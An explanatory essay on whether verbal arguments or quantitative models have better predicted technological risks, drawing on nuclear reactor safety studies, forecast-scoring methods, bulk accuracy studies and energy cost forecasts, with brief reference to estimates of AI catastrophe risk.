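# Verbal Arguments and Quantitative Models in Past Forecasts of Technological Risk

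## What are the two kinds of forecast, and what counts as being right?

A forecast of technological risk is a prediction of the harm that a technology may do. Engineers, regulators, scientists and critics have made such forecasts about nuclear reactors, engineered organisms, computer networks and industrial pollutants, some to warn and some to reassure. Most have either reasoned in words about how harm could arise or built a calculation that produces a number. Which method has the better record matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because much of the case that advanced AI is dangerous is reasoned in words.

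Nuclear power offers an unusually clear contrast between the two kinds of forecast. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated that a large American reactor had about one chance in 20,000 per year of melting its core. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined a serious accident at a Pennsylvania plant and concluded that such accidents are "bound to occur at some plant at some time". He argued that in a system that complex, where a disturbance in one part quickly reaches the others, small failures combine in ways that designers cannot foresee and operators cannot understand while they are happening. He thought that training and backup systems help but do not remove the problem. Perrow did not estimate a rate for such accidents,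 either in that paper or in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), which returned to the argument after the Japanese disaster.

The two statements sound like opposites, yet both can be true. Rasmussen's team expected about 100 American reactors by 1980, which puts the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country at one in 200 per year. Run that fleet unchanged for 200 years and the chance of at least one melt is about 63%; run it for long enough and a melt becomes nearly certain. Perrow's "at some time" has no date attached. (He did add a rough count: at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents so far, so about sixteen more in the next five years. But that is a trend carried forward, and nothing in his theory of complex systems produces it.)

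### Arguments, models and personal numbers

A verbal argument makes a case for or against a risk by reasoning in words about causes and mechanisms, without deriving a probability. Examples include Perrow's argument and the reassurance that a plant is safe because its backup systems are independent of each other. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that qualitative assessments generally end by describing the risk with an adjective, as "small" or as bigger than some other risk.

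A quantitative model is an explicit set of equations, a simulation or a logic tree that turns stated inputs into a number, so a critic can identify which input they dispute. Rasmussen's team used logic trees. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from a failed system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could have disabled it, for which engineers often have data. If, to use invented figures, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 such bursts, that path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Adding the rates for all the paths gives the rate for the plant.

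A numerical judgement is a probability or quantity that a person states from overall judgement, without a model that produces it. On the page it looks exactly like a model's output. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). That figure came from a poll of experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and the commission itself conceded that nobody knew the true value or ever would. The 1975 figure has the same unit and concerns the same industry, but a reader can trace it back through the trees. (The two numbers describe different accidents, so the gap between them is not in itself a disagreement.)

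A forecast pooled from many people's numbers is still a judgement, not a model. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining numerical judgements from experts. In the Delphi method, which the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces to the RAND Corporation, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and arguments, and revise their answers over several rounds. This guards against a domineering colleague, but the result is still a median of opinions.

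People routinely quote a personal probability of AI catastrophe as though somebody had computed it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examined a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the written rationales contained speculation about what a powerful AI might do, but no quantitative models behind the numbers. The 3% figure could still be right, but it has only as much authority as the judgement of the people who gave it.

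A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replying in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, defended stated probabilities because they let observers hold forecasters accountable by tracking who keeps getting things right. This is a good defence when hundreds of questions resolve, but a much weaker one for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

Some forecasts fall between the two kinds. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI by combining conditional probabilities, each the chance of one step given the steps before it. The calculation is a model, but its inputs can only be judgements because there is no record of such steps to count, and Bates stresses that the uncertainty in them spans several orders of magnitude. A logic tree that uses pump-failure data has the same structure and differs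 only in that its inputs come from recorded failures rather than opinions.

### Five things to be right about

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. When judging old forecasts, it helps to split the first question into whether something can happen and how it would happen, and to add a question about when.

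| Part of the forecast | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Can this harm happen at all? | One occurrence proves it; quiet years never quite disprove it |
| Mechanism | Through what chain of causes? | An investigation of the event |
| Likelihood | How often, or with what probability? | A count over many comparable cases |
| Size | How much harm? | Measurement, ideally of several events |
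| Timing | When? | The date |

Verbal arguments usually address whether an event is possible and how it would happen. People build quantitative models mainly to estimate its likelihood, size and timing. The question "which predicted better?" can therefore have up to five answers for the same event, and it is easy to credit a forecast with something it didn't predict. For example, a critic may describe the right chain of failures without forecasting how often it would happen, and a modeller may get the accident rate about right while missing the cause of the accidents that occurred.

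Forecasts are especially often wrong about timing even when they are right about the rest. A 2012 column in *Communications of the ACM*, *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, gives the example of MIT researchers who predicted in the 1960s that shared "computer utilities", forerunners of today's cloud, would be common by the 1980s. Their date was about 30 years too early. Anyone who built a business on it would have counted the forecast as wrong, even though it was right that such a service could exist.

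### How to score a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. The meteorologist Glenn Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time, so the forecasters were overconfident.

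Brier also proposed the score that now has his name. In its usual modern form, the scorer takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. For a 70% forecast of rain:

- it rains: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- it stays dry: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every score. On that scale, ten real forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. A forecaster has to score below 0.42 to show any skill beyond knowing the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable cases. Saying 30% every time would also have been perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is not enough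 to show skill.

All of this works for rain because it rains often, but rare disasters provide much less evidence. When Rasmussen's team finished, American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. If the true rate was the team's calculated one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a clean record was 99%. If the true rate was ten times worse, the chance was still 90%, and at a hundred times worse it was 37%. The clean record was therefore weak evidence about which rate was right. A single melt would have been stronger evidence, since it was about nine times likelier at the tenfold rate than at the calculated one. But the true rate would still have been very uncertain. A melt had about a 1% chance even at the calculated rate, and someone who searches through many forecasts is more likely to find an event that improbable,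 even if the forecasts were right.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They estimate that to be 95% sure the better forecaster gets the better score, we would need about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than skill does. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score, but nobody has that many resolved forecasts of technological disaster.

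### Obstacles to a fair comparison

Verbal forecasts are often too vague to score. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about a 65% chance, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean far less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

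The bare word "possible" is worse, because readers split into one group that takes it to mean nearly zero and another that takes it to mean nearly fifty percent, according to studies reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). People also read the same expression as a higher probability when the event would be more severe, even when the events are equally common (*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 2025). A warning of catastrophe may therefore sound more confident than its author was. Kent still wanted to keep "possible", but only to flag something important whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would make contingency plans. A verbal argument can serve that purpose well without giving anyone a way to score it.

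Forecasts also change what they describe. A self-defeating forecast fails because people acted on it, a pattern the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1936. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of warnings of mass starvation from population growth, which helped to spur farm research that made starvation less likely. In a false alarm, the thing people feared was harmless all along. In both cases someone predicted harm and none came, so a Brier score penalises them equally. To tell them apart, a historian has to ask who acted and what would have happened otherwise, which requires an argument about causes. The National Research Council judged a forecast successful if it led to better outcomes than having no forecast, so by its standard a warning can succeed by preventing the harm it predicted.

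People remember the forecasts that preceded disasters and forget most of the others, which can mislead them about who forecasts well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this with a simulation comparing an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51 and the ideal forecaster's was 0.64. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect an audience only after a catastrophe have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what people forecast, never by what happened. For a historical study, that means collecting reassurances and the warnings that came to nothing as well as the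 famous warnings.

The last obstacle is that the two kinds of forecast are not fully separate. Before Rasmussen's team could compute anything, it had to list the ways a reactor might fail, and it admitted that it had "no way of proving" the list complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered critics on this point by adding a category called "other", for every accident that nobody had thought of, and giving it a probability that analysts could revise as accident-free experience built up. They wrote that this takes the dispute out of "the verbal realm", but it does so only partly, because someone still has to judge the starting probability. Garrick later named incompleteness as the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis. A missing cause is a structural error, meaning an error in what the model contains rather than in its input values. If someone reasoning in words notices it first, that person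 should get credit for the mechanism, even if modellers later add the cause and publish the corrected number.

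## When past forecasts are scored in bulk, which methods do better?

A single accident cannot show whether models or experts forecast better, so several researchers have collected old forecasts, often hundreds of them, and graded them all. Their results favour simple formulas over experts' numerical estimates for quantities with long records of measurements, and give little sign that elaborate models do better than simple ones. But most of these studies grade forecasts of technical progress, costs or economic trends, and hardly any of the forecasts concern disasters. The studies also mostly leave out verbal arguments, because a grader needs a date or a quantity to check, so they usually compare models with numerical judgements.

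### Hit rates depend on the grader

In 1976 George Wise gathered technology forecasts that he could judge right or wrong and sorted them into 18 areas. According to the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, 45% of the forecasts in the median area were right, and the areas ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials. These are averages by subject, so they cannot show which method did better.

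Another famous set of forecasts was also about 45% accurate. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. The experts gave high ratings to pervasive business use of computers and low ratings to human hibernation. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Their wording leaves some doubt about this, but they gave innovations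 on a separate "less likely" list chances of up to 83%, so they must have thought the main list likelier than that.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher score. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements, with partial credit for half-right ones, and the average was 0.76. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. The main weakness, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". The sample also contains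 some contradictory forecasts, such as one that aircraft would have electromagnetic guns and another that they would not, so one forecast in each such pair was bound to be right.

That 0.76 is much higher than the 14% success rate that Kott and Perconti quote from an earlier study of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead. The earlier study counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could miss by up to six years. If the technology arrived ten years early, that forecast would fail under this rule but pass under Kott and Perconti's. The samples also differ, but the rules may explain a good part of the gap.

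The choice of grader can matter even more. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil have credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. The engineer Dan Luu graded the same list and got 7%. Luu also graded the well-known futurists in another Wikipedia list and found poor records throughout, with 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. People with deep knowledge of one field did better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. However, Luu chose these better forecasters from memory and admits that this may have biased the comparison.

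Hit rates are also hard to compare because some forecasts are much easier than others. Anyone can score well by predicting that world population will still exceed five billion in ten years. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser complains that old forecasts rarely come with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, to show how hard they were. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a 45% hit rate is good or bad.

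### Trend lines, large models and experts

Albright graded the 1967 forecasts on computing and communications as about 80% correct, and those in every other field as below about 50%. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with scores of 0.87 for sensing, computing and command systems and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

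*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, and it is the source of the 14% figure. Of the nine attributes it tested, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. The paper also concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In a 2012 follow-up for the Defense Department, quantitative forecasts were again the most accurate.

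The next study did not support using experts for questions of possibility and models for questions of timing. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, graded 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins, who had also worked on the 2013 paper, kept the 30% rule. The table gives the results for methods with more than ten forecasts, after Mullins dropped twelve outliers.

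| Method | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at some date | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 49% (38 of 78) | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 42% (15 of 36) | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 38% (41 of 107) | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 31% (40 of 128) | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Experts | 17% (10 of 58) | 33% | 10 years |

Here the experts came last at predicting both whether and when something would happen. (The timing errors cover only events that did happen.) Quantitative trends did significantly better than experts and scenarios, but their lead over models could easily be due to chance. The effect of time horizon also disappeared, with forecasts more than 20 years ahead doing about as well as ten-year ones.

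The evidence on experts is much weaker than it looks, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single Delphi study that RAND published in 1964. According to the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, RAND had asked participants to list breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. That is much harder than extending a curve. Some of the answers are also poor tests of forecasting. One forecast was for a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for soldiers by 1984, although armies had had the bazooka since 1942. Half of the successful quantitative trend forecasts likewise came from one NASA report. Without that report, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to a little under 40%, about the same as for models. The significance tests also treat every forecast as independent, but forecasts by the same people in the same document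 are not.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time under the study's assumptions. This doesn't follow for the experts, who scored 17%. The test could only detect whether a method was worse than guessing, so passing it is not evidence that a method was better. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study, partly because it treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which produces some odd grades.

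Mullins's figures at least fit an older finding about elaborate models. In a 1978 book, the political scientist William Ascher compared past forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what happened. He concluded that accuracy depended mostly on a forecast's core assumptions, such as the birth rate in a population forecast, and that a sophisticated method could not make up for a bad or outdated assumption. In 1981 he called the accuracy of complex economic and energy models undistinguished. He still thought them useful because they keep track of how the parts of a system affect each other and preserve counterintuitive results. Ascher's evidence comes from forecasts that people made for their own purposes, so forecasts made with better methods may also have differed in their assumptions, dates or the difficulty of their questions.

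The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by writing the questions himself. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts to assign probabilities to political and economic outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Because the options were fixed, he knew how well random guessing would do. He could also apply simple extrapolation rules to the same questions, and their forecasts were more accurate than the experts'. This is better evidence than a collection of old reports, but most of the "long-term" forecasts he could score by 2005 covered only three to five years.

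Psychologists have made the same comparison for predictions about individual people, between "clinical" prediction, in which a professional judges the case, and "mechanical" prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the facts. Mullins cites a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues (2000) as part of the evidence that quantitative methods predict more accurately. But its subject is even further from technological risk than Tetlock's, because a formula for patients can draw on the outcomes of many earlier patients.

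### The closest test: energy costs

The best direct comparison for technology is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021). It checks experts' and formulas' forecasts of the same quantities, starting from various past years, against actual costs in 2019. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, the device that splits water to make hydrogen. The expert forecasts came from structured elicitations, in which specialists gave a range as well as a central estimate.

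The formulas were of two types. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, makes cost fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting production)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, so something that costs $100 now will cost about $51 after three doublings. The generalised form of Moore's law instead makes cost fall by a fixed percentage each year. Neither formula contains any engineering. A modeller estimates the rate of decline from past data and assumes that it will continue. (Wright's law also needs an assumption about future production before it can give a cost for a particular year.)

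The formulas did better than the experts. Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true value 90% of the time if the forecaster is well calibrated. The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the institute of one of the researchers. The formulas' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. In the team's new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the formulas'. The researchers want future expert elicitations to do more to reduce overconfidence.

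But for five of the six technologies, both methods gave central estimates of cost that were too high. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces, which a formula fitted to earlier decades could not take into account. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that over five recent years each doubling of onshore wind cut costs by 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate. Most of the experts the laboratory surveyed in 2015 did not predict this faster decline, and a modeller who used the long-term rate would have missed it too.

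The test is also small, covering only six related technologies. Two are wind technologies, two are electrolysers, and the same climate policies affected several of the six. If one shared cause made experts too pessimistic about all of them, the six results might provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones. No forecast ran for longer than ten years. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

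Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and forecasting the years that followed. Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close. The formulas' success with the six energy technologies was therefore probably not a fluke, although this test did not compare formulas with experts.

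A modeller who chooses a formula still has to use judgement. For electrolysers, the modeller must decide whether experience in one region lowers costs in others, and whether experience with one design lowers the cost of another. *The structure of technological learning* shows that different reasonable answers give materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate. These decisions are therefore a possible source of structural error, which a more careful estimate of the learning rate would not correct.

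Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's traits than about its future cost. A new technology has no cost history from which to estimate a learning rate, and experts do badly when asked to guess its future cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised for each site. They then matched the answers to learning rates seen in technologies with similar traits. When they tried this on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

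### Does this carry over to rare disasters?

Formulas have an advantage when the same kind of case recurs. Past cases show how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and the formula applies that weight every time, whereas a person is swayed by a recent case or a vivid detail. When feedback is quick, an analyst can also refit the formula if its forecasts drift away from the results. A cost series provides both repeated cases and quick feedback, with a new measurement every year or so.

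Rare accidents provide very little data for scoring forecasts. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of n accidents gives that rate to within roughly 1/√n of its value, or about 10% for 100 accidents and about 50% for four. A count of zero gives only an upper limit, so the clean record of American reactors up to 1975 did little to test the Rasmussen team's figure.

Fault trees ease the shortage of data, because pumps and valves fail often enough for their failure rates to be estimated. But even thousands of pump records cannot show whether a fault tree includes the right combinations of failures.

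When data are scarce, the formula loses its advantage, but experts don't necessarily do better. They have had no practice with feedback either, and they have a poor record of forecasting the costs of new technologies. They probably still give ranges that are too narrow, since nothing about a rare disaster would correct that habit.

Extrapolation also fails when nobody asks what caused the trend. In 2001 Kurzweil argued that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu points out that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil also expected computer performance to grow at an accelerating rate. Luu recalls that semiconductor engineers widely expected the opposite because they knew which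 physical limits were coming. The engineers, who could explain the mechanism in words, made the better forecast, but Luu picked this example because Kurzweil had failed.

Disease forecasts resemble forecasts of technological harm more closely than most of this evidence does. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compared public health experts with a computational model and found that their strengths were complementary. The experts could explain their reasoning, and the paper suggests incorporating it into future models. But the model was basic, and outbreaks produce regular counts, unlike reactor meltdowns.

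Researchers have also begun to score the reasoning itself, which could eventually give verbal arguments a track record. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) sorts the written reasons of tournament forecasters into patterns and compares them with accuracy. Its starting hypotheses were that forecasts would be more accurate when the reasons used analogies, statistical reasoning, or a blend of statistical and causal reasoning. The researchers predicted no effect in either direction for causal reasoning alone, which is what most verbal warnings contain.

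The bulk studies provide almost no evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out nuclear, chemical and biological warfare. Tetlock asked experts whether particular states would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within 10 or 25 years, but when his book came out in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones.

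## Did reactor accidents match the calculated risks?

Nuclear power is one of the few technologies for which engineers calculated the rate of a rare disaster and then ran the machines long enough to check. Worldwide, more reactor cores have melted than the calculations implied, though the size of the gap depends heavily on which reactors and accidents one counts. The engineers did better at identifying what could go wrong. In 1975 they pointed to the kind of accident that destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

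### How a fault tree leads to an accident rate

Analysts calculate these rates with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of component failures in fault trees and event trees, as Rasmussen's team did. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every ten years and must then run its cooling pumps on two diesel generators. With invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

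1. A fault tree lists the ways one generator can fail. It may not start (0.006), a crew may have taken it out for repair (0.003), or someone may have left a fuel valve shut (0.001). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds them and gets 0.01.
2. The pumps lose power only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
3. An event tree follows the accident from the start. Outside power fails (0.1 per year), both generators fail (0.0001), and the crew cannot restore power before the core overheats (0.1). The product is 0.000001, or one melted core in a million reactor-years.
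4. The analyst does the same for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and so on, and adds up every path that ends in a damaged core.

The total is the plant's core damage frequency. Real models are very large. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation, according to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018).

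The multiplication in step 2 is right only if the generators fail independently. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 power cuts a single cause, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel, disables both. The chance of losing both is then about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, and the rate for the whole path is eleven times as high. A third generator hardly helps, because it cuts the chance of independent failures by another factor of 100 but a shared cause can still disable all three.

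Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup diesel generators when a tsunami struck in March 2011. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) calculates that if each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once, and three reactors melted down. It also flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, but one of four outside power lines there survived and the operators saved the reactors.

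Raju's calculation is deliberately crude, and modern analysts do allow for common causes of failure. The Leibstadt model has 350 groups of components that might fail together. But analysts have to think of the shared cause and estimate how often it would disable the whole group, and early analysts often did neither. In 1966 General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure by assigning each of three subsystems a one-in-100 chance of failing and multiplying the three. According to the American Nuclear Society, the company later put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

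Timing can also make failures dependent. Analysts usually multiply the rate of triggering events by the share of the time that a plant's protections are down. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that this generally gives too low an answer, because protections may be likelier to be down just when trouble arrives. Imagine a plant that is badly run for a tenth of the time. In those months triggering events come once a year instead of once in ten years, and protections are down 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. Multiplying the averages gives one melted core in about 2,800 years, but the true rate is one in about 900. (The error would go the other way at a plant that took equipment out of service only in quiet periods.)

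### The 1975 study and its critics

Before the *Reactor Safety Study*, attempts to calculate accident rates gave very different estimates, which regulatory staff considered useless. In the mid-1960s, a contractor with very little operating data could conclude only that major accidents would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years. Another attempt, which combined judgement with failure data, gave estimates from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion.

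In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, Norman Rasmussen gave the Atomic Energy Commission a guess that the chance of a melted core with serious health effects was about one in a million per year. His team's draft of August 1974 put the chance of a melted core at one in 17,000, and the final report put it at one in 20,000, both far higher than the commission's staff had expected. The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. The team thought that most melted cores would hurt nobody, and it still put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million. But the fault trees also showed that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, which the experts' guesses had missed. Regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks.

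The executive summary was much more reassuring. In it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the study, estimated that 100 reactors together had about one chance in a million per year of killing 1,000 people, about the same as a meteorite. The NRC put the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

After complaints from critics and Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which would make the figure too low, and had ignored operators' ability to improvise, which would make it too high. The group was certain only that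 the study greatly understated its uncertainty. It also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. This is a serious objection, since experience at the time amounted to a few hundred reactor-years.

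EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, published a reply arguing that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. For the core-melt rate, that means a best guess of one melt in 240,000 reactor-years and a worst case of about one in 5,000. EPRI nevertheless agreed with the review group that the study understated the uncertainty, and thought its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

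Four months after the review, the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. The commission also said that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk. It told its staff that they could still use PRA to compare one accident path or design with another, but should not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any decision.

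The Three Mile Island accident followed ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. It was a small leak made worse by human error, and Rasmussen's team had listed both among the main contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, says the accident rescued PRA because the official inquiries that followed called for more of it.

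The team deserves credit for identifying the mechanism, though it described a class of accident and not the exact sequence. It was also not quite the first. Although General Electric produced an absurd reactor safety figure, it had also made a good verbal argument in the 1960s that regulators were overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

### How many cores should have melted?

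Raju counted eight commercial reactors whose fuel had melted by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979, though Raju gives 1977), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011). By then the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so about one core had melted per 1,900 reactor-years, roughly ten times the rate calculated in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

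To see whether bad luck could explain the gap, we can use the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of n accidents when they happen independently and at a steady rate:

P(n) = mⁿe^(−m) ÷ n!

Here m is the expected number of melts, the rate times the reactor-years. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, m is 15,247 ÷ 20,000, or 0.76. The chance of no melts is 47%, and the chance of eight or more is about one in 700,000.

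This is not a fair test of the study, which covered only large water-cooled reactors of the types then used in the United States. The Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled, Chernobyl was a Soviet graphite design, and Greifswald was a Soviet version of the pressurised-water reactor. That leaves Three Mile Island and the three Fukushima reactors, which were of an American type. The table gives the same calculation for narrower groups, using regional reactor-years from Wheatley and colleagues.

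| What is counted | Reactor-years | Melts expected at the 1975 rate | Actual melts | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, all eight | 15,247 | 0.76 | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |
| World, Fukushima as one accident | 15,247 | 0.76 | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| North America, western and northern Europe, Japan, South Korea and India; American types only | 12,600 | 0.63 | 4 | 1 in 250 |
| The same, Fukushima as one accident | 12,600 | 0.63 | 2 | 1 in 8 |
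| United States only | 4,300 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 in 5 |

The 12,600 reactor-years include British gas-cooled and Canadian heavy-water reactors, which makes the comparison more favorable to the study than it should be. Fukushima could count as one melt or three. The formula requires independent melts, and one wave caused all three, but the study stated its rate per reactor. The strictest comparison uses only American plants, and their record is barely evidence against the study. It is stronger evidence against EPRI's best guess of one melt in 240,000 reactor-years, which implied about a 2% chance of even one American melt.

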